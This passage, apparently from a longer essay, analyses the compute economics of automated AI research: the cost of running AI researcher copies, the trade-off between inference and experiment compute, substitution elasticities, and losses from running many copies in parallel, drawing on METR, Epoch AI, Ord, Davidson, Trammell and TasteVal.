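GPT-5 made no real progress on the speedrun. Its apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them, as did those of Claude Opus 4.1. For work that a model cannot do, w is effectively infinite, so adding chips does not help. The figure of 0.8 to 8 million therefore applies to GPT-5 doing METR's software tasks, but not to GPT-5 doing research.

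*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports another measured cost. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in training AI models for a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the training of small models for their experiments. Eight hours of one copy's time therefore cost about $180, though a copy may get more or less done in eight hours than a person does.

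### Caching, idle time, failed runs and larger models

The rack example assumes that agents do not reuse their KV caches from one step to the next. If they did, the time needed to read the caches from memory would limit the rack's output. At 30% of the rated memory bandwidth, reading a 128,000-token cache for each of 1,000 output tokens takes 26 milliseconds in total, which limits the rack to about 38,000 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Caching could therefore raise the number of agents almost fourfold, and by more for models with smaller caches. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that caching removes all the compute needed for input, while Epoch AI's calculation assumes it removes none, so the actual saving is probably somewhere in between.

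The example also assumes that the rack is always busy. Commercial services need spare capacity for peaks in demand, and *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that they use only half of their capacity. A research operator can do better by queuing work for the night, but its agents often have to wait for experiments to finish. When METR let agents run several experiments in parallel, the agents spent their inference budget about twice as fast, which suggests that they had been waiting about half the time. Other agents with work to do can use the chips while one waits, but this is harder to arrange for an operator with one rack and a handful of projects than for one with hundreds.

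Failed runs raise w. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts, and the operator can recognise the successes without using more compute, each success takes two attempts on average and the count halves. In practice, failures are concentrated in certain tasks, which the agent may never complete however often it tries. Checking also takes compute. In the speedrun, METR had to rerun each promising solution more than 40 times to separate real gains from noise. The human contributors METR interviewed also spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The estimate of 16 hours includes at least some of that time, so only failures beyond the human rate should count against the AI.

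Costs are also hard to predict. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), they varied by up to a factor of 30 when the same agent repeated the same task. These differences largely average out over thousands of agents, but they could make the output of a small number of agents vary widely from day to day.

A larger model lowers T. Kimi K3 has about three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, the model in the rack example, so with short inputs the rack would produce about a third as many tokens. The loss should be smaller with long inputs, because K3's design uses less compute for attention. The larger model may also need fewer tokens or fewer attempts for the same work, which would lower w and could even raise the number of AI researchers the rack can run.

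For well-specified software work, 100 to 1,000 workday-equivalents per rack is still a reasonable range, because caching may make up for idle time and failures. For open-ended research, the speedrun suggests a few dozen.

### If ability comes from more inference per task

A developer can make a model more capable by training it further or by letting it use more inference on each task, such as by reasoning for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if most future progress came from inference. Extra inference, unlike extra training, increases the compute needed for every task. If w rises a hundredfold, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord adds that this could mean the same number of copies working a hundred times more slowly, rather than fewer copies. The number of workday-equivalents is the same either way.

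After a hundredfold rise, the rack in the example would provide 1 to 10 workday-equivalents a day instead of 100 to 1,000. A medium fleet would need as many chips as a large one needs now, and a large fleet would need 17 to 170 million H100e. Dean forecast a world total of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027.

Weights would then be worth less on their own, because downloading or stealing a model saves less when inference makes up more of the total cost. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and somewhat less worrying as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread. This supports the view that scarce compute limits who can use open weights for research.

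There is some evidence that a model's ability depends on how much inference compute it uses. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better on a hard mathematics test the more inference it used. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, so developers cannot replace training with inference indefinitely.

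In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to examine how an agent's cost changes with task length. He divided each model's cost by the hours a person would need for the same work. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per human hour at its cheapest and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, as much as METR's human engineers cost. If these figures are right, w rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of a model's ability, and research tasks are often near that limit.

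The true increase is probably smaller. The costs in METR's chart are per-task spending limits, and agents often finish well below them. A few expensive successes on very long tasks can therefore raise the apparent hourly cost of shorter ones. Ord also notes that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and may have been several times too high. The essay shows that w can vary widely for a single model, but it is weak evidence that the cost of an hour's work rises as models improve.

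Ord makes an exception for actors who need only a few tasks done, such as someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. They can use far more inference on each task. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The exception applies less well to a research programme, which usually needs many tasks done. But a developer with little compute could still benefit by using most of its inference on a few important decisions, such as which experiment to run next, and less on routine coding.

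The number of copies may also recover over time through distillation, in which developers use a lot of inference to get good answers and then train a model to give similar answers with less inference. They can then give the improved model extra inference and repeat the process.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to find better ones, and further training taught the network to predict the search's choices. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had put a lot of ability into the weights, but the system still needed search to play far better than people.

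Ord doubts that this will work as well for language models. Progress might level off quickly, or each round might need a larger model or take too long. Go has a clear winner, which makes it easy to tell whether a move was good. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but many research judgements do not. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had publicly shown repeated distillation producing such large gains in a language model. OpenAI had, however, reportedly used many runs of o1 to make training data for its successor, o3.

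If distillation does work, a developer that releases its distilled model lets everyone who downloads it run many more copies, including those who could not have afforded the inference used to produce its training data. If the developer keeps the model private, only it gets this benefit, and everyone else still has to pay for long inference.

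## Running AI researchers versus running their experiments

An AI researcher and its experiments usually run on the same stock of chips. Even if an actor has enough inference compute to run many copies of the researcher, the compute left for experiments may limit how much they discover.

### How much compute experiments take

AI companies spend far more on exploring ideas than on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 made up only about $500 million of the R&D total. The rest went to test runs, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data (training data generated by models).

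*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's figures, assuming a rental price of $2 per H100-hour.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending in one year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
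| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Remainder | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |
| H100s the remainder would rent all year | 260,000 | 6,200 | 10,800 |

The remainder is an upper limit on experiment spending because it also includes inference used to write synthetic data. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs and waiting, so they account for a smaller share of the arithmetic operations than of the spending.

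Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying what works elsewhere has not freed compute-poor developers from the cost of experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is consistent with followers skipping most experiments by copying, but Z.ai's share is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Leading laboratories can also learn from smaller rivals by reading their papers and studying their open models.

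These companies relied mainly on human researchers in the years covered. METR's NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough figure for AI researchers. Eight hours' worth of progress cost $1,200 there, and experiments typically accounted for $840 to $1,080 of that, or 420 to 540 H100-hours at $2 each. A small fleet, delivering 100 workday-equivalents a day, would therefore need about 2,000 H100s for experiments but only 250 to 750 H100e to run the copies. A medium fleet would need about 200,000 H100s for experiments, not far below what OpenAI's R&D spending could rent in 2024.

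### What laboratory researchers expected

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies what would happen if labour became abundant. In the scenario in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), each employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company gets free extra compute to run the copies.

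The researchers expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. The most cautious expected three years of progress in two years, while the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. Four of the five gave a speedup of between 1.5 and 3.3 times for at least one period they considered.

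The researchers disagreed about how much copies could save by designing better experiments. One put the gain at 15%, and others at two to five times. Several saw more potential in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. One researcher suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, might not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

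Forethought found the five respondents through its professional networks, and their estimates are guesses about a situation nobody has seen. The question also covered all progress in AI capabilities, some of which comes from larger training runs and would not speed up with more labour, so research itself could speed up more than they estimated. The scenario assumes free compute for the copies, so it cannot show how an actor should divide a limited stock of chips.

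### A formula for labour and experiment compute

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is research output, or the pace of progress in AI software.
- L is research labour, from people and AI copies together.
- K is experiment compute.
- a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other.

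Y, L and K all equal 1 at the start, so L = 10 means ten times the original labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is below zero, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When ρ is above zero, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, multiplying labour by ten while experiment compute stays the same gives about 2.8 times the output. L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63, and K^ρ is 1, so their average is 0.815, and 0.815^−5 is about 2.8. A hundred times the labour gives 6.0 times the output. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and output approaches 0.5^−5, or 32, times its original level.

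Suppose a developer has a hundred times the labour of a leading laboratory's original team but only a tenth of its experiment compute. L^ρ is 0.398 and K^ρ is 1.585, which average 0.99. Output is 1.04, so the extra labour barely makes up for the missing compute. The table repeats these calculations for other values of ρ, keeping a at 0.5.

| ρ | σ | 10 × labour | 100 × labour | Unlimited labour | 100 × labour, a tenth of the experiment compute |
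|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | 1.04 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 3.2 |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit | 33 |

A tenfold increase in labour gives similar results in most rows, so we can learn little about ρ from small increases. The results differ widely only when labour grows a hundredfold or more, which nobody has yet observed in AI research.

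The ceiling also depends on the weight a. If an actor divides its budget efficiently, a is the share it initially spends on labour. In the speedrun, the labour cost was inference, which took 10% to 30% of the budget. With a in that range and ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour would raise output only 1.7 to 5.9 times, instead of 32. The agents may not have divided their budgets efficiently, but the ceiling is clearly much lower for research that depends heavily on experiments.

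The formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output, which leaves out duplicated work among copies. It also treats ρ as constant, though ρ may change as researchers find new ways to work.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data cover staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the compute used for training.

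Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. The size of the response gives σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimated σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

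Their other model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments on the scale of a company's largest models. It calculates this number by dividing research compute by training compute, because each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. This model gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

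The answer therefore depends on which model is used, and the data are too weak to show which is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the estimate of −0.10 comes from data with no variation in the input it concerns.

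Spending figures from Epoch AI cast further doubt on the ratio. They imply that R&D compute outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as final runs at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai and three times at MiniMax. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant within each company, but nobody has shown that it did.

Later reviews leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. In a note published by METR (2026), two economists do not find the evidence overwhelming for any single bottleneck, including experiments and inference.

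### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Tom Davidson expects compute to hold back AI research less than economic estimates suggest. His Forethought paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes an argument by Epoch AI that used an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, or ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited labour could make AI software progress only about six times as fast.

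Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by many powers of ten. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's figure, but the true value could be either lower or higher.

Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise within days or weeks. They can certainly rewrite code that quickly, but they may have to wait for experiments to learn which new way of working is better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers used more coding agents. OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably, so the record does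 not show that labour had replaced compute. The company still calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Another reply is that ρ below about −0.3 implies an implausibly low ceiling on the speedup. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited, extremely able researchers could not make progress at least ten times as fast. They could improve every part of the software, run smaller tests and stop bad ones early. The five interviewed researchers were less confident. With 900 times the labour and a = 0.5, a speedup of 3.3 corresponds to ρ of about −0.56, while a speedup of ten corresponds to ρ = −0.2. Both the researchers' answers and Davidson's intuition about the ceiling are weak evidence.

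Davidson's strongest reply is that research needs compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must stay close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

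Given that history, progress probably does not strictly require near-frontier experiments. But staff and total research compute grew over the same decade and may have made up for the loss, so the history does not show that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips. How much a compute-poor developer is limited also depends on its goal. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it can run as many experiments near its own frontier as the leader can near theirs if its models are a tenth as large, but only a tenth as many at the relevant size if it wants to match the leader's largest models.

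Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Better researchers could raise the ceiling by choosing better experiments, but running more copies of the same model may not improve those choices.

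Some research does not need many large experiments. For example, developers can improve the software around a model, its prompts or its fine-tuning data with little compute. This helps compute-poor developers most, but relying on such research restricts them to part of the field.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. At those values, experiments would hardly slow the early stages of automation but could hold back the later ones. Davidson also gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within one year, better software alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. The replies justify wide uncertainty about ρ but do not establish Davidson's narrow range.

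### Better experiments instead of more

Choosing experiments better could reduce the compute needed to run them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data, training language models and fine-tuning.

In each run, the model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same Coder, and the models were judged against the best human attempt at each task.

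The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is 2 if a model needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that takes the best expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores improved more steadily, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. The recent acceleration is therefore mainly in reducing the compute models need to reach a good result, rather than in improving their final results.

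In the constant-elasticity formula, the multiplier works like extra experiment compute. With ρ = −0.2, a = 0.5, a hundred times the labour and a tenth of the experiment compute, a multiplier of 2.3 raises output from 1.04 to 2.0. It also raises the ceiling from 32 to 74. But a leading laboratory can use the same model or a better one. If open models follow the same trend four months behind, a developer that depends on them gets about 40% as much from each unit of experiment compute as a developer with the best closed model.

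Several features of the tests probably make the multiplier higher than it would be in frontier research. The tasks come with a quick, reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant. The experiments are also small and run one after another. A multiplier of 2, which means reaching the same result in half the time on one chip, may not mean that a large cluster could do the same research with half as many chips.

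The task designers also chose the problems, and none of the 540 submissions checked for originality contained a newly invented component. Most successful runs combined published methods. Models that make progress this way may continue to need experiments to find out which combinations work.

TasteVal also measured whether a Researcher can save experiment compute by using more inference. In one version, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The confidence interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no gain. If the estimate is right, the extra thinking cost very roughly $140 a run and saved about 11 GPU-hours, worth $28 at the study's assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The extra thinking would pay for itself only if each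 experiment needed more than about five H100s.

Models may eventually skip some experiments by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that each score would match the last one and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

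The tests also show that the need for experiment compute depends greatly on the kind of research. A human run cost $9,123 on average, mostly for about 75 hours of an expert's time at $119 an hour. At 40 GPU-hours per run, an expert would use about four H100-hours per workday, around a hundredth of the figure for the speedrun. At this ratio, a small fleet would need fewer than 20 H100s for its experiments, rather than 2,000. TasteVal uses problems chosen to suit a single chip, so 20 is closer to a minimum than to a typical requirement.

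### When running the copies is the limit

Experiments matter less if an actor cannot run enough capable AI researchers to propose and interpret them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the supply of AI researchers. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

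More work on some research tasks cannot fully replace work on others. In Tadepalli's main calibration, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited copies raise research capacity at most 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Research capacity also cannot exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI researchers that the chips can run. An actor with few chips may therefore gain little when a new model can do more tasks, because the actor has to spread the same inference compute over all of them.

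Tadepalli used past trends to estimate what would happen if AI systems did more of the research while compute and human staff stayed fixed. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubled both efficiency and the limit set by capability. In the central estimates, each doubling raised efficiency 2.1-fold, barely enough, and the capability limit 11-fold. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, and both conditions held in 49%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) used a different model and reached a less favourable result, estimating that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises AI research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed.

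Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same capability, but how much work they get from it depends on their chips. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the tighter constraint but leaves out experiment compute, so the finding does not show that inference compute runs short before experiment compute does.

Once AI can do all of a researcher's work, leading laboratories will probably run short of compute for experiments before they run short of compute for AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as current systems. These companies employ thousands of researchers, so research labour could grow about a thousandfold without a matching increase in experiments.

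### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

An actor gets the most research from its chips when one more chip would add as much to output by running copies as by running experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, this gives the best share of chips for running copies, s:

s/(1−s) = a/(1−a) × p^(ρ/(1−ρ))

Here p is the amount of labour each chip can provide, relative to the start. With a = 0.5 and p = 1, the best split is half and half. If new software then lets each chip do ten times as much research labour, the best share for running copies falls to 41% with ρ = −0.2, and a hundredfold improvement lowers it to 32%. Labour has become plentiful, so the actor should move chips to experiments. With ρ = 0.61, the value from Whitfill and Wu's first model, a tenfold improvement would instead raise the share to 97%, because the extra labour could replace most experiments.

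Small departures from the best split of chips between AI researchers and their experiments lose little output. If ρ = −0.2 and the best share for running researchers is 50%, any share between 30% and 70% loses at most 10% of output. But a 90% share loses nearly half, and a 99% share loses almost 90%. An actor that uses nearly all its chips to run AI researchers would therefore lose most of the output those chips could produce.

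Running the models took 10% to 30% of the cost in the speedrun but about 65% in TasteVal. A TasteVal run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which 40 GPU-hours would account for $100. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how they divide their research compute between running models and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list this split among the most useful figures companies could publish, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it.

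Without a reliable value for ρ, an actor can watch for queues. If finished proposals are waiting for chips, it should run fewer copies or have them think longer about which experiments to propose. If the chips set aside for experiments are idle, it can run more copies. OpenAI's experience suggests that a large laboratory can quickly find other uses for its chips. When it restricted experiments with its Astra models in August 2026, their GPU allocation for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

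A small actor that owns only eight B300s would need all of them to run Kimi K3, leaving none for experiments. If it buys tokens from a provider instead, it can use all eight GPUs (about 20 H100e) for experiments. That would support about 110 workday-equivalents a day on research like TasteVal's, but only about one on research like the speedrun.

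## Why a thousand copies do not do a thousand times the work

A thousand copies of an AI researcher do less than a thousand times the work of one, even with enough chips for all their experiments. Some copies repeat what others have done, all of them spend effort on coordination, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. These losses usually grow with the number of copies.

### Duplication, coordination and sequence

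Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to have the same ideas and the same blind spots. In majority voting, for example, many copies answer a question independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

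Copies can avoid some repeated work by messaging each other, but every message takes tokens to write and read. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports a test of groups of 4 to 128 agents on one artificial task, in which performance peaked at 16 agents and then fell. The peak would be different for another task, model or way of communicating.

Even if copies coordinate perfectly, they can't divide up steps that must happen in order. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, including 10 days of such steps. Ten copies could finish it in 19 days, 100 copies in 10.9 days and 1,000 copies in 10.1 days, so the last 900 copies save less than a day. A laboratory could put those 900 copies on other projects, but these may be less promising or depend on the results of the first. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams of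 agents did much better than a single agent on tasks that split up easily, but sometimes did worse on sequential ones.

### Trammell's argument about parallel research

The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that these limits could matter a great deal once AI systems do the research. The argument starts from the difference between rival and nonrival goods. A robot is a rival good, because one factory's use of it prevents another's. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many robots by repeating the same process. An idea is nonrival, because any number of people can use it at once, so a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Doubling research inputs therefore doubles progress only if the extra researchers can do different useful work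 at the same time and combine their results.

The usual growth models include diminishing returns, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes in parallel. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is another example.

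In simplified form, the effective input to research is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min(N, P)

N is the number of researchers, and P is the number that current tools can use productively. In AI research, P is finite partly because each step of a training run needs the result of the previous one. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. They cannot simply try everything at once, because even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

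After automation, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Trammell's model has three possible outcomes:

- If P grows at least as fast as research input, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If P grows more slowly than research input but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

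Trammell does not estimate which outcome is most likely. A shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so there is little historical evidence about the ceiling. The ceiling could also be much higher for AI copies than for people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share code and experiment logs without training. Developers may eventually make copies that think differently from each other, though today's copies are much less diverse than a human team.

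The argument gives good reason to think a ceiling exists, but how much the ceiling matters depends on how high it is. If researchers together can use at most 10,000 workday-equivalents a day, a large fleet can do no more than a medium one, whereas a ceiling of ten million would not affect either.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a related limit, a minimum time for producing each generation of AI. Growth would speed up until developers reached that minimum, continue at a steady exponential rate for a while, and then level off.

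### Effective effort and λ

The usual shorthand for the losses from working in parallel is:

effective effort = N^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is normally between 0 and 1. Doubling the effort takes twice as many copies at λ = 1 and four times as many at λ = 0.5. Trammell objects that the formula puts no upper limit on effort, but it is a useful approximation over a limited range.

A thousand times as many copies give about 32 times the effort at λ = 0.5 (1,000^0.5) and about 126 times at λ = 0.7 (1,000^0.7). The table shows other cases. A medium fleet is 100 times as big as a small one, and a large fleet is 10,000 times as big.

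| Advantage in copies | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 631 | 10,000 |

The same exponent, λ, affects how long a smaller workforce takes. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a developer that permanently moves part of its AI workforce from improving AI to other uses. If the developer keeps a tenth of the workforce on AI research, reaching any level of ability takes 3.2 times as long at λ = 0.5 and 5 times as long at λ = 0.7.

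### Where estimates of λ come from

Many estimates start from the history of research. In a standard growth model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × N^λ

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A has grown at a steady rate, then β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of N. Growth rates alone therefore give the ratio λ/β but not λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts the ratio above 1. The central values in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* imply a ratio of about 1.39. That ratio fits λ = 0.5 with β = 0.36 just as well as λ = 0.7 with β = 0.50.

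Values of λ for people may also be wrong for AI copies. New employees bring different training and ideas, so they may duplicate each other's work less than copies do. But a company that hires thousands of people usually has to accept less able ones and train them, while every copy is as good as the first. No company has ever multiplied its research staff by a thousand at once. Trammell suggested on an Epoch AI podcast that progress might grow with the square root of research inputs, which means λ = 0.5, but this was an illustration rather than a measurement.

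Tests on AI agents are more direct but very small. OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems, discussed them in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Noam Brown*, and the main figures also appear in a Chinese translation by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*. On some tests, four agents finish in half the time one agent takes, at twice the total cost, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. The pattern is similar with sixteen agents, but slightly less efficient. Brown said that web searches divide extremely well and mathematics fairly well, and guessed that writing a novel hardly divides. OpenAI's published measurements stop at about 16 agents because larger tests cost so much.

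Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help finish work sooner, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly. Naam also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That would correspond to an exponent λ of about 0.1, but the evidence is weak because the number of experiments also depends on available chips and is a poor measure of what researchers learned.

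A λ of about 0.5 fits Brown's results for up to 16 agents, but there is no good estimate for thousands of agents doing AI research.

### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Chan and colleagues expect automation to make the research workforce larger, faster and smarter. Extra inference compute mainly makes it larger. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, but those copies do less than twice the work because of the parallelization penalty, λ.

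Making copies faster avoids this loss, because a copy that thinks twice as fast does twice as much work without adding coordination. If every copy becomes s times as fast, effective effort is s × N^λ, as long as thinking is what limits the work. But faster copies use chips less efficiently. In Dean's example, making each copy 30 times as fast meant running 1/440 as many copies. The faster copies together provide about 1.4 times as much effective effort if λ = 0.5, but only 0.4 times as much if λ = 0.7. The two options are equal at λ = 0.56, so an operator would need to know λ quite precisely to choose between them.

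Beyond a certain point, adding ordinary GPUs barely speeds up a single copy, as vLLM's measurements of Kimi K3 showed. Specialised chips can run a copy faster. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's researchers often start experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and the company expects the faster model to let them complete several rounds in a workday. This helps only when the experiments are short, because a faster model does not shorten training runs.

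More capable copies choose more useful experiments and make fewer mistakes. Developers improve capability mainly through training, so everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same improvement. Extra inference can also improve a copy's work by letting it think for longer, with diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares gains in inference efficiency to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers, while a more capable model does not.

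Better judgement could have a large effect on AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's estimate of how fast models' research judgement improves into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone made progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. This result depends on an assumption about the kinds of judgement TasteVal does not measure.

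### The Navier–Stokes swarm

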